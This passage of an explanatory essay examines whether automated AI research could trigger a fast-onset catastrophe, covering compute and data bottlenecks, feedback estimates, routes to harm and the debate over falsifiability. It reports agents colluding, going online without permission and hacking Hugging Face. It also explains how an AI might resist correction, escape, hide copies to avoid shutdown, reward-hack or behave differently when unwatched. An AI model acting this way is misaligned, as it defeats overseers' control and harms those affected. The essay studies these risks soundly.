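| −1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 | 24 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 18 | 109 |
| 0 | none | 32 | 1,000 |

Estimates of ρ for the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speed-up between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of −0.4 from American manufacturing, which limits the speed-up to about 6. If AI research resembles manufacturing in this respect, limited compute would stop an intelligence explosion soon after it began.

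Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), doubts that estimates from economic data apply to automated AI research. In those data, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research would raise it by a factor of many thousands. The data also cover extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a small survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. He also finds it implausible that the ceiling on the speed-up is below tenfold, since unlimited superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the failures early. He puts ρ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute, between −0.2 and 0. In that range,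 a thousandfold increase in labour still makes progress 10 to 32 times as fast, and the ceiling matters mainly later on. But the range is Davidson's judgment, and he allows that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, which need less compute as software improves. The usual objection is that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs show what will work at that size, and those runs keep growing. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world had enough compute to run fell over the past ten years, yet software progress did not slow. But total compute rose enormously over the same period, so this record is weak evidence of what would happen if compute stopped growing.

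Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies respond by buying so much more of it that its share of their spending rises, the two inputs can replace each other fairly easily. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures this. A value below 1 implies a ceiling on how much adding only one of the inputs can increase output.

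Whitfill and Wu got contradictory estimates of σ from two ways of measuring compute. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, which implies no ceiling. When they counted how many experiments of the largest size each company could run, σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is within the margin of error of zero, and at zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because a unit of compute became cheaper over the decade while an experiment at the largest size became more expensive. Chan and colleagues explain that better algorithms do not remove the bottleneck in the second case, because they lower the cost of experiments and of the largest training runs by the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second, pessimistic estimate, but with little confidence. They had to infer every company's research compute from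 its training compute, using a ratio reported for OpenAI in a single year.

A separate problem is that some innovations work well only at large scale. Anson Ho of Epoch AI discusses them in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), drawing on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. With 10^15 arithmetic operations of training, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. With 3 × 10^16 operations it was 26 times as efficient, and if the trend continues to 10^23 operations, the advantage exceeds 20,000. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Progress that seems to come from a steady stream of discoveries may therefore come largely from two old ones that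 became more valuable as companies bought more hardware. The 20,000 figure is a long extrapolation, though, to 100,000 times as many operations as in the largest experiment.

If progress depends on scale in this way, the estimates of r are too high. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes that if software would have improved only half as fast without growth in training compute, r would be half as large, which could "very plausibly" block an explosion. But Ho's estimate of software progress would raise r. He thinks software efficiency now grows about tenfold a year, not threefold, although his 80 per cent range runs from twofold to fiftyfold. Since r is proportional to the continuous growth rate, moving from threefold to tenfold growth multiplies r by about 2.1. For the estimate from OpenAI's data, the two adjustments almost cancel out, leaving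 r at about the threshold (0.96 × 2.1 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.0).

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this dependence on scale may partly reflect what companies have been looking for. A company that expects ten times as much hardware next year has reason to seek methods that work best at that scale. If hardware stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that this may be difficult, because his team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithms that most improve large models also need the most compute to discover and test.

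The two sides disagree less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent probability that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks, but puts the probability of that much software progress in a year at about 15 per cent. Even a slower acceleration could be too fast for most institutions to keep up with.

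### Data, difficult tasks and waiting time

Language models learn mainly from human writing. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies already get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. Much of AI research allows the same approach, because an AI can change a training method, run it and measure the result.

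Forethought's 2026 analysis describes two further obstacles. Today's AI learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote. When AI invents something equally important, no such material will exist, so AI may be worse at using its own invention than at using the old method. AI will also have to produce training examples better than any human expert could provide, which is harder than recording an expert at work.

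According to the analysis, both obstacles would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, because they would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the first three doublings take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. If each took 50 per cent longer, they would take 6.8, 5.1 and 3.9 months, so each would still be shorter than the last. The argument fails if the proportional delay grows from step to step. That could happen if good data became harder to make as AI moved further beyond human knowledge, but nobody has measured whether it does.

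Tasks that AI cannot do set a different kind of limit. Suppose AI does nine tenths of a project instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. The project then takes a tenth of the time, and making the AI better at its share cannot shorten it further. A similar limit applies inside the software. If two processes use equal amounts of compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress will probably come in spurts, each ending when the part that AI has not improved becomes the obstacle.

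They also report a test by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR set AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. Each 1 per cent of extra speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their gains levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The result comes from one task, but it suggests that adding a lot more AI labour can stop producing further gains.

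Progress elsewhere might make up for such bottlenecks. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek study this possibility in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues build on. In the paper's model, progress in one area of technology also speeds up the others. A matrix, or table of numbers, records the strength of every link, and progress accelerates if its largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined feedback, exceeds 1.

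Suppose that 1 per cent better software raises the rate of software improvement by 0.6 per cent, and that hardware has the same effect on its own rate of improvement. Neither loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration alone. But if 1 per cent better software also raises the rate of hardware improvement by 0.5 per cent, and the reverse, the largest eigenvalue of the combined system is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Because this is above 1, both accelerate. Fast enough automation of both kinds of research could therefore, in principle, outweigh the delay from tasks that are hard to automate. The hardware loop is slow, though, because it requires building factories and making chips.

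The last thing that could slow the process is the length of training runs, which can be three months or more. Forethought's 2025 report on automated AI research argues that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient and could keep shortening them. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company can train the same model in 9 days instead of 90, or train a better one in 90 days, but it can't use the full gain for both. Developers can also improve an existing model without repeating the main training run. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far developers can go with either shorter runs or these improvements.

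### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that its growth would speed up even if compute and the number of human researchers stayed the same. They multiply three quantities: how much software improves when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when software improves. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1.

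They set the first quantity at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. For the third they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, and get 6.5. The second quantity must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

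The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower still.

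This is less reassuring than it seems, because an average can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho believes, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. But research inputs may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would mean that each unit of effort produces less, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, but that their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

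### Measurements from inside the companies

Chan and colleagues cite figures Anthropic has published on how much of its own work AI does. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

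These figures are good evidence for premise 1, since they show AI quickly taking over expert work, but they are much weaker evidence for premise 2. If AI does 26 per cent of the work instantly and people do the rest as before, the whole job becomes only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Writing code may never have been the slowest part of research. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but lines of code vary in value. Anthropic has tested research judgment, which many people expect AI to acquire last, more directly by comparing AI and human decisions about research. Its Claude Mythos Preview model did better than the human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025.

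AI's research abilities are still uneven. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on slightly older models. These models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they seldom solved complex debugging problems. We would expect such variation if a few hard-to-automate tasks were to become bottlenecks.

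METR tracks how fast AI itself is improving, which none of these figures measures. It uses the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. Chan and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months at first, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by the middle of 2028 AI will be able to complete tasks that take an expert several months.

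Progress on this measure has clearly sped up. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would a large increase in compute, better data or one unusually good idea from a human researcher. To tell these causes apart, the companies would have to show how much of the improvement came from AI's own work. It would also help to know whether doubling times keep getting shorter, since the new workforce alone would cause a single jump to a faster pace, even with r below 1.

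Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures of AI ability and found that three began to rise faster around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The fourth, a set of unusual programming problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change in pace. When the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, AI wrote only a small part of the code, even at Anthropic. The acceleration therefore came mostly from human researchers finding a better way to train models.

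### What researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers before most of these measurements were made. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 named technical limits that made them doubt explosive growth. Compute came up in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two of these thought the real difficulty would be recognising which ideas are good.

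Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts to overcome. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched earlier objections turn out to be false, and a current company researcher thought that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. A doctoral student agreed that anyone who raises it at a university risks looking like a crank. Sceptics answered that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

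The same suspicion applies to the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, since both companies gain from appearing to be ahead. But this motive does not easily explain everything their staff say. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to set mandatory safety rules. Such rules would also bind OpenAI, although a leading company may lose less from them than its competitors would.

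Forecasts from outside the companies have been more cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study from August 2025 that asked how likely the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware and software gains, was to triple by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting world events, said 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is not directly comparable with the others, because such an AI could exist without tripling the rate of progress.

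## From fast-growing capability to catastrophe

Rapid progress in AI leads to a fast-onset catastrophe only if the resulting systems can do irreversible damage (premise 3), some of them do it (premise 4), and people cannot stop them in time (premise 5). Accounts of rapid AI progress often leave these steps implicit, as if highly capable systems would inevitably cause a catastrophe.

### Three routes to harm

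Dangers could grow faster than the defences against them. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. If designing a vaccine takes two months and producing and delivering it takes ten, a vaccine that AI designs instantly would still take ten months to reach people. Computer security may be more evenly balanced, because attackers and defenders both work mostly with software and can both use AI. The order of discoveries also matters, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon might arrive before its developer has adequate safeguards.

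The physical world also slows attackers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who reject the idea of a fast takeoff, discuss this in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). A biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how, so governments can make attacks harder now by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials. This is a good reason to doubt that expert-level AI would lead straight to a pandemic. But once a contagious virus is spreading, the attackers need nothing more, while the defenders still have to wait for factories to produce what they need.

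People could also lose oversight of AI research. Researchers who hand their work to AI have fewer chances to notice faults and eventually lose the expertise to recognise them. They could use AI to check AI, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and Chan and colleagues report that recent systems have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system might then corrupt the successors it helps to build, or escape its developer's computers and keep running elsewhere.

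In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to take cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, worked together, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute also reported that agents had acted outside their instructions during cybersecurity tests that year. These incidents support premise 4, because they show that AI agents can do serious things their operators neither intended nor allowed. They support premise 5 less strongly, because people discovered the break-in and outside investigators published a report on it within weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

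The third route is a failure of the checks on power, which could happen without misalignment. Courts, legislatures, companies and states restrain one another only while none of them is vastly more capable than the rest. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might attack first. A group with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key officials. In the longer run, a government that has automated its main functions needs the cooperation of fewer people, so a small group could seize power more easily.

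Such a lead may not last, because AI capabilities spread. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best systems are at most a few months ahead of those that anyone can use. But a lag of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If progress became ten times as fast, rivals three months behind would be missing 30 months of progress at the old pace. Chan and colleagues are more hopeful for other reasons. They suggest that AI may surpass people at hacking or mathematics long before it surpasses them at everything, which would give societies time to respond, and that it could also speed up safety research.

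### Why AI systems might turn on people

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument for misalignment. Designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a capable system may end up with a somewhat different aim. Whatever that aim is, the system will be more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, gathers resources and prevents anyone from changing its goals. The system therefore has a reason to resist when its designers notice the mistake and try to correct it.

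In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that competition would defeat a plan to avoid the problem by building AI that takes no interest in human affairs. Companies want AI workers that help them beat their rivals, which already means acting for some people against others. If a system turned out to care only about abstract mathematics, its developer would build a more useful one.

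Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that current training methods will give AI systems aims that nobody can predict and that will almost certainly conflict with ours. They compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction but left us with a taste for ice cream.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, dispute the comparison with evolution in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that evolution can shape behaviour only through the genome, which stores far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think this is more like how a brain learns. For example, a child who grows up where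 everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

This reply weakens the case for wholly alien aims, but it doesn't rule out smaller mismatches. Barnett and colleagues themselves think the most plausible future risks include flattery of users and reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score without doing what its designers wanted. The harm a small mismatch could do depends on how powerful the system is and whether people can still correct it.

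### Getting it right the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares think people will have only one chance to make powerful AI safe. They divide the future into Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and After, when it could do both and so must never try. Engineers can test their safety methods only Before, but the methods have to work After. If the methods failed then, nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

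Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker AI systems will carry over to superintelligent ones. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, gives two reasons. First, an AI's mind will probably change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, and any successors it builds may work differently inside, so an engineer who applies what she learned from the weaker system is relying on an untested theory of how such minds change. Second, no laboratory test can fully imitate a real opportunity for an AI to betray its makers.

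Barnett and colleagues, who also accuse the book of making no testable claims, see no reason to expect a sharp line between Before and After. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through similar stages, strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, while people find faults and fix them. They say this has already worked for OpenAI's language models, which became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, observed problems and corrected these in later versions.

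A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replied that gradual progress does not remove the difficulty, because AI will still reach a point after which people can no longer learn from failures. Lessons learned before that point will have to hold after it, however slow the transition.

If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, most of what engineers know about one will be true of the next. But a gradual rise in ability can still produce a sudden change in behaviour. An employee who never steals while the auditors are watching may start on the day they leave, even though his skills and character haven't changed. On the other hand, systems of middling ability would probably misjudge their chances of getting away with bad behaviour. Some would act too early and fail, which would warn everyone else.

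How much people can learn from the intermediate stages also depends on how fast AI progresses. Suppose AI takes four years at today's pace to go from slightly dangerous to unstoppable, and finding and fixing a serious fault takes three months. Developers can then fix 16 faults one after another. If progress becomes ten times as fast, they have less than five months, enough to fix only one. If AI also makes the repairs five times as fast, they can fix eight. These numbers are only illustrative, but Mechanize's argument does require people to get faster at correcting AI roughly in step with its progress.

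Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects that they will not, at least by default, and that there will be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one participant thought that three years of working with near-human AI would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. That is a personal judgment, but it implies that even someone who accepts most of the argument might greatly lower their estimate of the risk if they expected slower progress.

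### Checkpoints

Many sceptics doubt that people would let any of this happen. Swoboda and colleagues call their reasoning the "checkpoints for intervention" argument, and assemble it from several remarks. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without them, and so would have a reason to keep us alive. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether humans wouldn't notice that an AI was exterminating them and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from deliberate misuse.)

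As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI can threaten humanity only after AI development has passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building the AI, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving the AI access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
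4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence would work. The system could trade on financial markets and exploit unknown flaws in software, so it would not need anyone to give it access to money or weapons. It would foresee attempts to shut it down, and could hide copies of itself or become so essential to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

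They find it more promising to intervene when developers are deciding whether to build it, but that works only if people recognise a dangerous system in advance and all the developers cooperate. New abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly, and competition gives companies a reason to play down risks. No leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for in 2023. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but a short delay at one company is much easier to arrange than a worldwide ban.

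The objection to the later checkpoints is convincing for a superintelligence, partly because a superintelligence by definition has every skill it would need. It is less convincing for earlier systems. Millions of copies of an expert-level system would still depend on a few large data centres, which their owner could shut down. But the owner would have to notice the danger and want to stop it, and an owner using the copies to seize power would not want to.

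The conclusion also needs a premise about whether the opportunity would be taken, and a fast transition would leave less time to take it.

### Slow adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan expect the effects of AI to arrive slowly even if the technology advances quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: new methods and capabilities, products that use them, early adoption, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limits. In their newsletter of the same name, they give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

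They apply the same reasoning to self-improving AI, arguing that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. New medicines need clinical trials and new economic policies need testing in real economies, and societies probably won't let AI developers expand such experiments quickly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of testing could go beyond the last, whereas a program that learned chess by playing against itself needed only hours.

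The forecasters of the AI Futures Project expect a much faster transition. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), they argue that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users, not the most cautious. Kapoor and Narayanan had found that institutions making important decisions about individuals, for instance in criminal justice, mostly relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replies that doctors and lawyers did not wait for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. It also argues that because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the two decades spent on self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently AI learned rather than any fixed limit.

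The two sides are partly measuring different things. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but according to figures that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. A doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without the hospital changing how it works. Average use is the right measure for predicting economic growth, which depends on what most organisations do. A catastrophe might need only one reckless company or government, so the boldest users matter more for premise 5.

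AI companies are among the boldest users of AI. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares two scenarios. In one, researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation. In the other, which is Kapoor and Narayanan's, research advances only with feedback from practical use. The second is more realistic for most inventions, but when AI does AI research, the practical use happens in the laboratory, so the feedback can be very quick. Kapoor and Narayanan also hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample, because the agents responsible were internal ones that OpenAI was still testing.

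Kapoor and Narayanan's answer to misuse is resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They do not rely on slow adoption here, because they acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to change. For example, automated tools for finding security flaws in software have outperformed people for years, and although anyone could download them, they became a standard part of cyber defence. Kapoor and Narayanan add that attackers had the advantage for a period in the early internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. They also admit that resilience takes patient policymaking, which the American government has been bad at. If resilience takes many years to build, a fast onset would come before it was ready.

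Kapoor and Narayanan are more confident about misalignment. In September 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. The incidents of 2026 count against the claim that control is not particularly hard, at least for the controls that companies used. They also concede that if their view of AI is wrong, it will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

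### Losing control slowly

Slow adoption would not remove every danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe without any sudden takeover. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want. Competition pushes them to replace people, because those that refuse fall behind. Humanity could end up with no real influence over its future even if no AI had ever planned to take control.

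The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption. Society could survive each of these alone, but together they weaken its institutions until it collapses under a shock it could otherwise have absorbed.

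Neither account needs an intelligence explosion, so both remain possible even if premise 2 is false. A fast-onset catastrophe is hard to respond to because people lack time. A gradual one leaves them decades, but nearly every step benefits someone, and the people who lose influence also lose the means to object. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that giving up AI becomes very hard once it is deeply embedded in daily life and the economy.

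Slow change leaves more time for elections, lawsuits and policy experiments. Evidence for gradual loss of influence is therefore not evidence for fast onset, although a society that already depended on AI would be less able to cope with a sudden acceleration.

### Multiplying premises and listing routes

People who break the danger into a chain of premises tend to give lower probabilities than people who list the ways things could go wrong. The five-premise argument is conjunctive, meaning all its premises must hold, so each added premise lowers the probability. A list of routes to catastrophe is disjunctive, so each added route raises the probability, because any one of them is enough.

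Suppose that after an intelligence explosion, each of Chan and colleagues' three routes had a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. It could be as high as 30 per cent if no two could happen together, or as low as 10 per cent if the same conditions set off all three. This combined figure must then be multiplied by the probability of the premises the routes share. If the explosion itself has a 40 per cent chance of happening, the 27 per cent becomes about 11 per cent.

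Both methods are easy to get wrong. A long chain makes almost anything look improbable, especially if its author forgets that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. A list can include any danger its author can imagine, and may count the same danger several times under different names.

Cappelen and colleagues turn the question round and ask how humanity might survive. They identify four "survival stories":

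- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful AI has such goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues imagine someone who gives technical plateau a 10 per cent chance, cultural plateau 20 per cent, alignment 50 per cent and oversight 40 per cent, each on the assumption that the previous ones have failed. The chances of failure are then 90, 80, 50 and 60 per cent:

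0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

This person should therefore put the probability of destruction at about 22 per cent. Someone who gives each story an even chance gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. A pessimist who gives each story 10 per cent gets about 66 per cent, and an optimist who gives each 90 per cent gets 0.01 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues think such optimism is unreasonable given the difficulties each story faces, and conclude that the risk is at least about 5 per cent.

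They write that the optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but 6,561 is how many times more likely the pessimist considers destruction. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99 per cent and the pessimist puts it at about 34 per cent, so the optimist's figure is only about three times as high. The disagreement therefore looks much larger when one compares their chances of destruction than when one compares their chances of survival.

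Survival stories follow the same arithmetic as a chain of premises, because "technical plateau fails" means that AI becomes extremely powerful unless people ban it. The two framings differ in who bears the burden of proof. Take a cautious reader who refuses to give any speculative claim more than 20 per cent. If she applies this limit to four steps towards disaster, the chance of disaster is at most 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. If she applies it to four survival stories instead, the chance is at least 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. Her answers differ by a factor of at least 256, although she has learned nothing new. Cappelen and colleagues chose their framing partly to put the burden of proof on sceptics, which exposes assumptions that sceptics often leave unstated but provides no evidence about AI.

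Cappelen and colleagues' percentages also do not measure fast-onset risk. They cover several thousand years, over which even small yearly risks add up, and they include slow forms of destruction. A two-century plateau would not count as a survival story, but it would rule out a fast onset in our lifetimes. The list of survival stories may also be incomplete, as Cappelen and colleagues allow. One more story with an even chance of success would halve every estimate.

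Speed affects this calculation because fast progress makes several safeguards more likely to fail together. Suppose that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that alignment and oversight each fail 80 per cent of the time if it is fast and 20 per cent if it is slow, independently of each other at either speed. Each then fails half the time overall, so someone who ignored speed would put the chance of both failing at 25 per cent. The correct figure is the average of 0.8² and 0.2², or 34 per cent, nearly all of it from cases where progress is fast.

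## The objection that the risk cannot be falsified

Many critics think no observation could show that the premises behind all these percentages are wrong. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. Critics who call fast-onset risk unfalsifiable make four different complaints: that nobody can test the claim before the disaster, that believers make it fit whatever happens, that they replace each refuted route to disaster with another, and that nobody can check their probabilities against a record. A good answer to one complaint may not answer the others.

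### What Popper's criterion was for

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability famous. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, traced the idea to 1919, when, as a student in Vienna, he compared Einstein's theory of gravity with Marx's theory of history and the psychological theories of Freud and Alfred Adler. His friends admired Marx, Freud and Adler because their theories seemed to explain everything, but Popper came to think this was a flaw in the theories.

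Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could attribute the crime to repression and the rescue attempt to sublimation, the redirection of an impulse into something admirable. A follower of Adler could attribute both to feelings of inferiority, since one man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. If a theory can explain any behaviour equally well, no behaviour is evidence for it.

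Einstein's theory implied that the sun's gravity bends starlight, so stars near the sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed them in 1919 and found the shift. If it had found no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it, and that the more it rules out, the better it is. A successful prediction supports a theory only if people would have expected something else without the theory. Supporters can always rescue a refuted theory by reinterpreting it, but each rescue makes it less scientific.

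Popper wanted to separate science from pseudoscience. He was not asking when a theory is true or when people should accept it, because science often errs and pseudoscience may stumble on the truth. A theory that fails his test may still be important, but it cannot claim the support of empirical evidence. He thought nearly all scientific theories had grown out of untestable myths. In a footnote, he warned against rejecting ideas because of their associations, as Galileo did when he refused to believe that the moon causes the tides, probably because the idea resembled astrology.

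Some true claims are untestable because of when or where people live. In about 100 billion years, the expansion of space will have carried distant galaxies out of sight. Astronomers will then be unable to test the idea that billions of other galaxies exist, though it will still be true. Similarly, if a critic shows that fast-onset risk is unfalsifiable, nobody can cite observations in its favour, but whether the danger is real remains an open question.

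The falsifiability criterion also makes a reassurance about AI more scientific than a warning. A single AI catastrophe would refute the claim that no AI will ever cause one, but no period of safety, however long, could refute the claim that some AI eventually will. The reassurance's falsifiability is no help in advance, though, because only a catastrophe could refute it.

A deadline makes the warning falsifiable too. "Severe harm will follow within two years of the first digital general intelligence" is false if those two years pass without severe harm. Any claim of fast onset has at least a loose deadline, because fast onset means the harm arrives before institutions can respond.

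Even a warning that gives a date can be hard to test, because people may act on it. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose prophecy set off the events it foretold. A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. If governments restrict AI because of a warning and no disaster follows, it is hard to tell whether the restrictions worked or there was never any danger.

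### Nothing to test before the disaster

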